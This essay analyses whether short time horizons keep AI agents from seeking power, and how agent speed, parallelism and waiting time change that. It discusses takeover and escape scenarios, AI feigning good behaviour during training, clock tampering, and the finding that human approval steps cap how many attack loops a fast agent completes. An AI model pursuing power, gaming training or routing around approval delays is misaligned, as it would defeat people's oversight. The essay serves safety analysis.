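# How an AI's Speed Changes What Counts as a Short Time Horizon

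## Why are short horizons thought to make an AI safer, and where does speed come in?

In AI safety, an agent's time horizon is how far into the future its goals or plans reach. Some researchers regard a short horizon as a safeguard, because an AI that gives no weight to next year has little reason to gather money, computers or influence that would only become useful then. This property is usually called myopia. How much protection it gives depends on what counts as short. A person can do little in ten minutes, but a much faster AI could use that time to do planning that would take a person hours.

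### Why an AI might seek power

An AI has a reason to seek power by gaining resources, access or protection from interference, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It applies to people too: a school-leaver who has not decided whether to open a restaurant or sail round the world already has a reason to save money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the thesis with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running.

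*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) centres its argument about the dangers of advanced AI on power-seeking, which it distinguishes from an ordinary accident because the AI may actively oppose people. A capable AI with something to gain from keeping its power might work against the people trying to correct it, whereas the contamination from a reactor meltdown does terrible damage but does not resist being cleaned up.

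Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the step from "power would help to realise many goals" to "agents with those goals will pursue power", since people with scruples do not abandon them whenever they could gain a lot by doing so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis, but argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis does not help predict what the agent will do. According to this paper, the thesis is likely to predict better where an AI has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

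### The argument from myopia

Suppose that the thesis does hold for some AI. The argument that a short horizon would still keep it safe has three premises:

1. Gaining power takes time.
2. Power pays off later, when the agent uses it, while the effort and risk of getting it come first.
3. An agent that is indifferent to what happens after its horizon gains nothing from a pay-off that arrives after it.

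A myopic agent therefore has no reason to seek power that it could not both gain and use within its time horizon. Similarly, an employee on the last afternoon of a job has no reason to seek a promotion, because doing so would take some effort and bring no benefit before the job ends.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has an exact way to express this indifference. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines what an agent tries to maximise as

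G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, fifty steps of delay leave a reward with about half of one per cent of its weight. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes farsighted.

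*Open Problems with Myopia* describes the extreme case, a discount factor of zero, in an AI that imitates a human. If the AI gave weight to later steps, it might hand a person an overly simple plan now, because a person carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate afterwards. With a discount factor of zero, it never does this because it gives later steps no weight.

Myopia also removes a motive for behaving well only during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an AI that has picked up a goal its developers did not intend. If the AI plans myopically, it acts on that goal straight away, and training modifies it until it stops. An AI that plans over a long horizon can avoid modification by doing what training rewards, then pursue its original goal once training ends.

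Carlsmith discusses myopia as a possible way to control an AI's objectives. Developers may lack fine control over what an AI ends up caring about, but they could perhaps aim for a broad class of objectives that make power-seeking worthwhile in fewer situations. Short-term objectives seem to be such a class. An AI with a long horizon has more time to gain and use power that humans are not offering, and it can more easily justify a temporary sacrifice, such as feigning good behaviour to get deployed. A myopic planner has much less time. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that it is also more likely to give up a kind of power once it has finished with it.

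But even a short span can be enough for a lot of harm, especially from a very capable system, and the spans that are "short enough to be safe" can change if the amount one can do in a given span changes. The AI might also tamper with the clock. Carlsmith thinks myopia might well help, but there will probably be demand for AI that does long tasks, and training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce long horizons by default. On the other hand, myopia is a fairly coarse property, so developers may find it easier to instil or check for than most other properties.

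*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) later made the point about time an explicit condition. An AI's concern for consequences must reach far enough ahead for its bid for power to succeed and for the AI to then use that power. For example, hacking into extra computers might help with a coding task, but an AI that must finish the task in ten minutes might not have time. Carlsmith says the horizon required depends on how fast the AI can get and use the power. He still expects the most problematic kinds of power-seeking to take some patience, and the dangerous agents he pictures by default have horizons of more than a month.

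Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, calls this condition a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Those arguments often assume an AI that cares about the whole of the future, but a task such as making money over the next year justifies assuming a horizon of only about a year. Advocates of short horizons see this difference as an opportunity. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* calls for more emphasis on building AI systems that are just as powerful but work only over short horizons. Such systems might suit some of the work of guarding against dangerous AI. Carlsmith mentions searching code for backdoors and judging whether a proposed action looks suspicious.

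The argument has gaps unrelated to speed. An AI that valued power for its own sake would get its reward as soon as it gained power, so premise 2 would fail. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility, since training could turn a useful means into an end, though it departs from the traditional case for concern. He also allows for a stranger scenario, in which a very short-sighted AI helps another AI gain power because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will soon be rewarded for helping.

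### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writing on AI uses "horizon" for several quantities, and the argument from myopia concerns only how far into the future the agent's goals extend. For example, suppose a company runs a coding agent to maintain its booking website. The agent's goal is for the site to work until the office closes, eight hours from now. Before each command, the agent works out the consequences five steps ahead. The company's server stops every run after thirty minutes. In tests, the agent completes half of the tasks that take a human expert four hours.

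| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the agent cares about outcomes | Eight hours |
| Planning depth | How many steps ahead the agent looks when it chooses | Five steps |
| Deadline | The moment at which a run or task must end, whatever the agent cares about | Thirty minutes after the start |
| Task time horizon | The time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate | Four hours, at 50% |

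A deadline does not make an agent myopic. The booking agent has good reason to spend part of its half-hour on arrangements that will outlast the run, such as a program to restart the site or wider access for its next run. In Carlsmith's ten-minute coding task, the deadline and the goal horizon coincide only if the AI cares about nothing beyond that task.

A system's planning depth can also differ from its goal horizon. Carlsmith points out that a myopic system could still take on the sub-task of writing a long-term plan. It might think through ten years of a factory's operations, step by step, while caring only about answering the current request well.

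The task time horizon is the quantity most often reported in the news and the least connected to the safety argument. It comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. They then fit a curve to the AI's successes and failures to find the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The result measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and METR observes that agents are usually faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

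Hours of human labour are also an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

So an AI whose task time horizon grows from two hours to twenty has not necessarily begun to care about what happens twenty hours from now. The growth matters for safety because an AI that can do harder work can attempt more before the same deadline, which is the kind of change Carlsmith's qualification is about.

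### Clock time and thinking time

Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it. Subjective time is wall-clock time multiplied by the agent's speed ratio, s, which is how many times faster than a person the agent thinks. If an agent does in one hour the thinking that would take a person fifty, s is 50, and six minutes of wall-clock time equal five hours of subjective time. The word "subjective" does not imply that the agent is conscious.

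Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that a modern computer's clock can tick some ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. That ratio is not an estimate of s, because a computer may need a vast number of ticks for what a person would call a single thought.

Activity can also serve as a measure of time. A decision step is one cycle in which the agent takes in information and chooses what to do next. An action is a choice that affects something outside the agent, such as running a command or sending a message. An agent may go through many decision steps, rereading its notes and revising its plan, before it takes a single action. (Sutton and Barto use "action" more broadly, and include choices about what to think about.)

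The theory does not tie a decision step to a fixed length of time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows the steps to be any successive stages of deciding and acting. The agent with γ = 0.9 is nearly indifferent to anything fifty steps away, whether those steps take less than a minute or most of two months.

The three premises of the myopia argument do not mention clocks either. They hold for an agent of any speed, provided that its horizon is too short for it to win power and use it. To conclude that an AI with a horizon of ten minutes or a day is safe, one needs a further premise:

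4. A stretch of time that is short on the clock leaves room for only a little strategy.

Speed threatens the premise that little thinking fits into a short time. Among people, this premise hardly needs stating, because nobody thinks fifty times faster than everybody else. But an agent with a speed ratio of 50 can do more than eight hours' worth of thinking in ten minutes, and a month's worth of round-the-clock thinking in less than fifteen hours, even if servers, banks and people still respond at their own pace.

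## How much faster than people do AI agents work now?

In late 2026, AI agents finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, and leading models write tens of times faster than people speak. The speed ratio is hard to measure because it compares amounts of thinking. Writing speeds and task times are imperfect substitutes, but they suggest a ratio somewhere between three and a hundred, with whole tasks near the bottom of that range.

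### Why chips do not set the speed of thought

The figure of ten million for how much faster machines could think than people comes from dividing a chip's clock rate, about a billion ticks a second, by the rate at which a neuron can fire, about a hundred times a second. People who explain AI risk to newcomers sometimes illustrate it with slow-motion film of a train pulling in, in which the bystanders barely move. They then ask viewers to imagine machines that do ten million years of thinking in one calendar year.

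But each tick does very little. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists an output speed of 62.2 tokens per second for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, or about 16 milliseconds per token. In that time, a clock running at a billion ticks per second ticks 16 million times, while a neuron could fire once or twice. The brain can rely on such slow cells because billions of them work at once.

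Critics of the comparison also pointed out that faster computation gives off more heat, and that even programs that only identify objects in video, which are far smaller than the AI systems people worry about, had trouble processing sixty frames a second. Some thought a hundredfold speed-up was much more plausible. Most of the argument still holds at that speed, since an AI would do a century of thinking in a year and almost seventeen hours of thinking within a ten-minute horizon.

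### How fast models write

Today's models do much of their thinking by writing out tokens before they answer or act, so their output speed is some guide to how fast they think. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens per second. According to Anthropic figures cited in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and has an optional fast mode that multiplies output speed by up to 2.5.

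The table converts these speeds into words using the three-quarters rule. The speeds for people are rounded to 150 words a minute for speech and 40 for typing. The two rows for Fable 5.2 are upper limits calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speech | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2,400 | 16 times | 60 times |
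| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,800 | 19 times | 70 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 81 | 3,600 | 24 times | 90 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 200 | 9,100 | 60 times | 230 times |

Speech is probably a better comparison than typing, because finger speed limits how fast people type. But words are a poor measure of thought. A model may write several pages to reach a conclusion that a person sees immediately, and people do a lot of thinking without words. A model can also produce in one paragraph an analysis that would take a person an afternoon of false starts.

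Customers can also pay for more speed. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice the standard price. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) explains that companies now compete on speed because an agent's delays add up. The agent calls the model again each time it plans, acts, checks or corrects, and each call waits for the previous one to finish. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with the chip company Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing designed to respond with very little delay. In March it added a mode that runs its GPT-5.4 model 1.5 times faster with no loss of intelligence. By November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was recommending an "ultrafast" version of GPT-6.2 Sol, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

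The speed ratio can therefore change even if nobody retrains the model and its goals and abilities stay the same. Suppose a developer has concluded that an agent with a ten-minute horizon is safe at ordinary speed. A customer who switches on a fast mode could let that agent do up to 25 minutes of ordinary-speed thinking in the same ten minutes.

### How fast agents finish tasks

An agent also has to run programs, read the results and recover from mistakes, so its speed advantage over people is smaller on a whole task than in writing alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. It gives no exact figure because the time an agent takes varies greatly with which company runs the model and how testers set up the agent.

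Agents code faster than people, but METR attributes much of their advantage to taking fewer actions. They can often write a program all at once where a person would build it piece by piece, and they need to look up less. Suppose a person finishes a job in 90 actions of two minutes each, and an agent finishes it in 30 actions of one minute each. The person takes three hours and the agent takes half an hour, so the agent is six times faster overall but only twice as fast per action.

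This comparison makes the agents look faster than they are, for two reasons. It leaves out the tasks they fail, on which an agent may work for a long time and produce nothing. The people also start each task without context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions estimates that a specialist in the field could be as much as ten times faster than METR's figures. An agent that is six times faster than a newcomer might then be slower than the specialist.

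METR studied 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member actually spent and got time-savings factors between about 1.5 and 13.

These numbers measure how much time users saved, not how fast the agents worked. METR counted a ten-minute window as working time only if the person had typed at least one message in it. If an agent ran alone for an hour while its user sat in a meeting, that hour would add nothing to the time spent, making the saving larger than the agent's speed, but an agent that finished in one minute would still count as ten minutes of its user's time, which has the opposite effect. The estimates were also rough, typically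 within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, and usually too high. METR treats the savings as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became, partly because people give agents jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. If a line of code is about ten tokens, a single copy of a model working at Fable 5.1's speed could write that much code in roughly 24 hours, or one of the 11 days. Porting software also involves reading the old code, testing the new code and fixing what breaks, and faster writing does not shorten all of that equally.

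### Many agents are not one fast agent

A project can also finish sooner because more agents work on it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind a well-known gene-editing tool. CNN later reported a dispute over how much people had guided the search. Either way, the agents together did far more than 21 hours of work, so the length of the search doesn't show how fast each one worked.

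Multiplying 950 agents by 21 hours gives roughly 20,000 agent-hours, but no chain of thought in which each step depended on the one before could have lasted longer than 21 hours. If the agents worked ten times as fast as people, a ratio chosen for illustration, the search did the equivalent of up to a century of full-time human labour, but its longest possible line of reasoning was equivalent to about five working weeks for one person.

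How much the extra agents help depends on how well the work divides. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this. If a fraction f of the work must happen in sequence and N agents share the rest equally, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

If 5% of a job is sequential, 950 agents finish it about 20 times faster than one agent, and adding a million more barely improves on that. If half of it is sequential, 950 agents do not quite double the speed. These figures ignore the effort of coordinating the agents, so the real gain is smaller.

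A database search divides well among many agents because each can read its share without waiting for the others. Looking for a weakness in thousands of computers would divide in the same way. Agents could not split up a negotiation like this, because each offer depends on the reply to the last one. The speed ratio as defined here describes a single agent, so 950 agents with a ratio of ten are not equivalent to one agent with a ratio of 9,500.

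METR's staff show the same effect on a smaller scale. The person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR could not establish that the extra agents caused the savings, but a figure such as "13 times" may partly reflect several agents working at the same time.

### Why the task time horizon is not a speed

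METR makes a similar distinction when it defines task length. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for particular facts also counts as many short tasks, because many people could split the work. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By METR's definition, the DNA search was not a 20,000-hour task.

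The task time horizon is thus measured in hours of connected human work, and the AI's own running time plays no part in the calculation. As Fithian sets out, METR's original method models the probability p that an AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects how capable the AI is, and β how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The only time in the equation is how long the task takes a human, so an AI that took twice as long over every task but succeeded just as often would have the same horizon.

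The equation also doesn't include the AI's goals. Dividing the time a person would need for a task by the agent's speed ratio gives an estimate of how long the agent will run. At a ratio of eight, a task that takes a person sixteen hours takes the agent two.

Sixteen hours is also where METR's established measurements become unreliable. METR added a warning about this in May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. If an AI solves most of the collection, there are few failures to estimate its limit from.

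The resulting uncertainty is large. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central number literally. Choices in the analysis also matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

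The human times are uncertain too. According to Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

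METR has since extended the range with an update published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original collection. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older collection, though the lengths of the longest new tasks are still estimates of how long people would need.

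AI agents have much shorter time horizons in everyday work than in tests. Naam compares METR's test results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about four hours. In the companies' own work, Naam finds the same success rate on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. An agent may therefore work very fast and still fail at many tasks that would take a person half an hour.

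## How much strategic action fits into a short deadline?

How much strategic action a fast agent can fit into a short deadline depends mostly on what it has to wait for. Its extra thinking time is worth much less if it must keep waiting for something slower. In an hour, it could carry out a long campaign against computers or have a brief exchange of messages with people, but it could do almost no laboratory work.

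### The compression argument

According to one argument, a deadline that would defeat a human schemer might give a fast AI all the time it needs. If the AI thinks s times as fast as its human opponents and the deadline is T away, it can do sT of thinking before time runs out, while they can do only T. At a speed ratio of 100, the opponents get less than four days of thinking for each of the AI's subjective years, so the AI can prepare an answer to every move they might make before they have made one.

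Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup landed. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage.

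In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast minds. They discover that their universe is a simulation on a computer belonging to slow, unintelligent aliens, and they plan their escape. They take thirty of the aliens' minutes to study alien psychology and persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then five more to work out the network's protocols. They then break into servers, send orders to laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some mailed vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. The campaign lasts three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans.

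Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion. Persuasion and protocols take up only 35 minutes of the three days, so much of the rest must have been spent on laboratory work, the post and the helper with the vials. In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI a million times faster than people taking a similar route, and guessed that it would need about a week. The minds in the story are 60,000 times faster than that AI, yet they finish in just under half the time. Both timings are guesses, but even Yudkowsky, who was arguing for the power of speed, assumed that couriers and laboratories would limit how quickly the work could be done.

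### A loop of thinking and waiting

Bostrom's teacup example has the same problem. A cup falls from table height in about 0.4 seconds. If a shop's web page takes half a second to load, the cup lands before the first page appears, and the ten-thousandfold mind experiences that half second as more than 80 minutes. The mind could still read the papers if it had already downloaded them.

A simple model separates the two kinds of time. The agent thinks, acts, waits for the world to respond, and uses the response to decide what to do next. Let c be the thinking in each loop, measured in the time a person would need for it, and let w be the wait. The thinking takes c/s on the clock, so before a deadline T the agent completes

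T / (c/s + w)

loops, rounded down. Extra speed shrinks c/s towards zero but does nothing to w. The number of loops therefore cannot exceed T/w at any speed.

Suppose, for illustration, the deadline is one hour, each loop needs 30 minutes of human-speed thought, and s is 50. The agent then thinks for 36 seconds per loop. If it is probing software that responds in 5 seconds, each loop takes 41 seconds and the agent completes 87. A person completes one and falls ten seconds short of finishing another. If each loop instead ends with a message to someone who takes ten minutes to reply, the agent completes 5 loops, and even an infinitely fast agent would complete only 6.

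| Wait in each loop | Person | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (software) | 1 | 87 | 529 | 720 |
| 1 minute (a slow program) | 1 | 37 | 58 | 60 |
| 10 minutes (a person's reply) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 day (a laboratory result) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thinking and waiting take equally long when s equals c/w. Above that ratio, even infinite speed would at most double the number of loops. In this example the ratio is 360 for software and 3 for human replies. At today's speeds, an agent would already be near its maximum number of loops when it deals with people, but far below it when it deals with computers. A fast mode that multiplied its speed by 2.5 would raise the number of software loops from 87 to 185 and leave the number of loops with people at 5.

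By the same arithmetic, Carlsmith's coding agent, which has a ten-minute deadline, could complete 14 software loops at a ratio of 50. It could not complete even one loop that required waiting ten minutes for a reply.

The model leaves out two things that favour the agent. First, in the model, the agent sits idle during each wait. It could instead prepare for every likely answer, although it still could not complete more than T/w loops. Second, the model counts only actions whose results come back in time. An agent that didn't need to see the result could spend the hour preparing one message or program and release it in the last second. The ceiling limits how often an agent can learn from the results of its actions, which matters most for plans that need correcting along the way.

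### What speed cannot hurry

The most common objection to the compression argument is that an AI would still face long waits wherever power depends on physical processes or other people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, gives one of the fullest accounts of these bottlenecks, although Amodei expects AI to change the world a great deal. He imagines AI systems that work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but rejects the idea that they would transform everything within seconds or days, because cells, animals, hardware and human conversations all run at their own speeds. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence because each builds on the last.

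Amodei writes that in biology, growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that the most likely limit in chip research, robotics and biomedicine is the rate at which laboratories can run experiments. Some ideas take far longer to confirm. A quick test would have wrongly favoured Ptolemy's Earth-centred model over Copernicus's Sun-centred one because, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in the interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits, made worse predictions.

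Machines also limit how fast an AI can act. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so moving something a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the energy. An AI that took over a drone could decide almost instantly where to send it, but the drone could fly only as fast as its motors and batteries allow.

People can become slower when machines speed up. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard of software companies that had adopted AI. Developers produced 30% more code, but there was no statistically significant rise in finished software, and the average time to review a change rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. If people must check everything an agent produces, a faster agent makes the queue longer. The loop formula treats w as fixed, so it underestimates the delay for a fast agent.

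A similar gap between individual and company speed appears at Anthropic, whose research METR examined for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Exaggeration may explain some of the gap. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the staff's answers to informal polls as very weak evidence. METR also warned that making each person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

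Human slowness is a safeguard only when the agent needs something from people. Otherwise it helps the agent, because people are also slow to stop it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can step in immediately, but the company as a whole contributes only the procedures it worked out beforehand, perhaps over months. An agent attacking computers could finish its 87 loops before an organisation had held its first meeting about the attack.

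### Ways round the waiting

Defenders of the compression argument reply that many worthwhile targets are digital. An agent that never leaves a network can reach software, passwords and computing power, as well as money where banks have automated their payments. Work done entirely in software can also speed up. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that, according to Sundar Pichai, Google completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, though it adds that such comparisons are almost impossible to check.

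An AI without a body may still be able to act in the physical world. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that AI systems could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. But cars and hired helpers would still move at their usual speed. Amodei imagines AI that runs hundreds of times faster than people but takes only ten cognitive actions for each of theirs. He does not explain the difference, but waiting could account for it. In the loop model, a 300-fold speed advantage shrinks to tenfold if every half-hour of human-speed thought comes with about three minutes of waiting.

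The value of the digital reply depends on whether fast activities can replace slow ones. METR (2026) faced this question when it analysed an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff produced. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, staff who can code faster will move their time to whatever is now holding them up. On that assumption, coding must have become at least 23 times faster to produce only eight times as much code. An agent with a short deadline will likewise look for the route with the shortest waits, and speed helps it most if it can reach its goal by purely digital means.

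Where the agent does need people, it can wait for many of them at once. Suppose it needs one helper, and each person has an independent 1% chance of agreeing. One message will probably fail, but 300 messages sent together have a 95% chance of finding somebody, without lengthening the wait. Similarly, Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another and that scientists could pursue them in parallel.

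Waiting for many responses at once saves time when an agent is searching, recruiting or testing many candidates. It doesn't help when each step depends on the last answer, as when an agent tries to win one particular person's trust. Contacting many people also makes the agent more likely to get caught. If 300 people receive a message and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

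Better thinking can also reduce the number of attempts a plan needs, which is the moral Yudkowsky draws in *That Alien Message*. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, so a video of them would contain no usable trace of that attraction. To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

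Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. But titotal's objection is about the kind of data the images contain. Even a 400-megapixel photograph shows almost nothing if it was taken with the lens cap on. The objection is convincing for new physics, though titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results could have reached today's theories much faster than people did. Most plans for gaining power would not need new physics, however. They would need good predictions of how people and computer systems behave, and an AI already has a great deal of evidence about both.

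Reducing the number of attempts a plan needs saves time however long each wait is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a plan that needs k successes takes k/p loops on average. Raising p from 25% to 50% therefore halves the number of loops, even when each one lasts a month. A fast agent can try to raise p by thinking longer before it acts. Success rates vary widely with the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the software that serves its models to users. If repeated attempts were independent, each success would take an average of about 1.3 attempts for monitoring and four for the code.

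The table matches these replies to the steps of an imagined strategy.

| Step | What the agent waits for | What shortens the step |
|---|---|---|
| Researching and planning | Almost nothing | Speed alone |
| Breaking into a computer | Software, for seconds or minutes | Speed, because the work is digital |
| Finding a willing helper | Replies, for minutes or days | Asking many people at once |
| Winning one person's trust | A series of replies | Fewer wrong moves |
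| Developing a new material | Experiments, for days or years | Running experiments side by side and choosing them better |
| Building a factory | Construction, for months or years | Very little before a short deadline |

Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around many of the slower steps, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. The fast minds in Yudkowsky's story similarly build machines that don't depend on the aliens' pace. But inventing such shortcuts requires feedback loops that still run at the old speed, so these shortcuts help an agent with years ahead of it much more than one with an hour.

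### How far speed stretches an hour

The stretch can be measured by how long a person would need to complete as many loops as the agent gets through in an hour. That number of hours is

(c + w) / (c/s + w)

If a person needs half an hour of thought per step and the agent thinks 50 times faster, an hour of the agent's time is worth about 44 hours of the person's when each step includes a 5-second wait for software. That falls to a little under four hours when each step includes a ten-minute wait for someone to respond. If each step needs a day in the laboratory, the agent's hour is worth only about 61 minutes of the person's time, and neither would get a result before the deadline.

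Changing an agent's permissions can matter more than changing its speed. Suppose a company's agent must wait ten minutes for a manager to approve each payment, and the company then lets software approve payments in five seconds. The agent goes from 5 loops an hour to 87 without getting any faster. If the manager still had to approve each payment, even an infinitely fast agent would complete only 6 loops an hour.

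## Should a horizon be counted in seconds, in actions or in decision steps?

The best unit for an agent's horizon depends on the question. Counting in seconds shows whether people have time to respond, and counting in decision steps shows how elaborate a strategy the agent can follow. Neither shows how much harm it could do, because a single action can have effects that last for years. The choice of unit matters most when an agent speeds up, since a horizon fixed in one unit then shrinks or grows in another.

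### Four ways to count

Suppose an agent maintains a website and takes one decision step every ten seconds. Its developers want it to care only about the next ten minutes, which at this speed is the same as the next 60 steps. They then move it to faster hardware, and it takes a step every second. Ten minutes now contain 600 steps, and 60 steps last only one minute. The developers must decide whether they meant ten minutes or 60 steps. (The example assumes that the agent never waits for anything slower than itself. Waiting would reduce the difference.)

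They could also count the agent's actions or the computation it uses. The table compares the four units.

| Unit | What it bounds | When the agent speeds up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How far the outside world can move on before the horizon | More thinking and more actions fit inside the horizon | The agent may misread the clock or tamper with it, and the rule may not say whether time counts while the agent is paused |
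| External actions | How many times the agent affects something outside itself | The same number of actions takes less time | One action can start a program that runs for a year |
| Decision steps | How many times the agent can take in information and change course | The same number of steps takes less time | The count depends on how one divides up the behaviour, and helpers may have counts of their own |
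| Tokens or computation | How much reasoning the agent can do in total | The same amount of reasoning takes less time | A better model gets further on the same amount, and ordinary programs that the agent starts use no tokens |

### Discounting by the step and by the second

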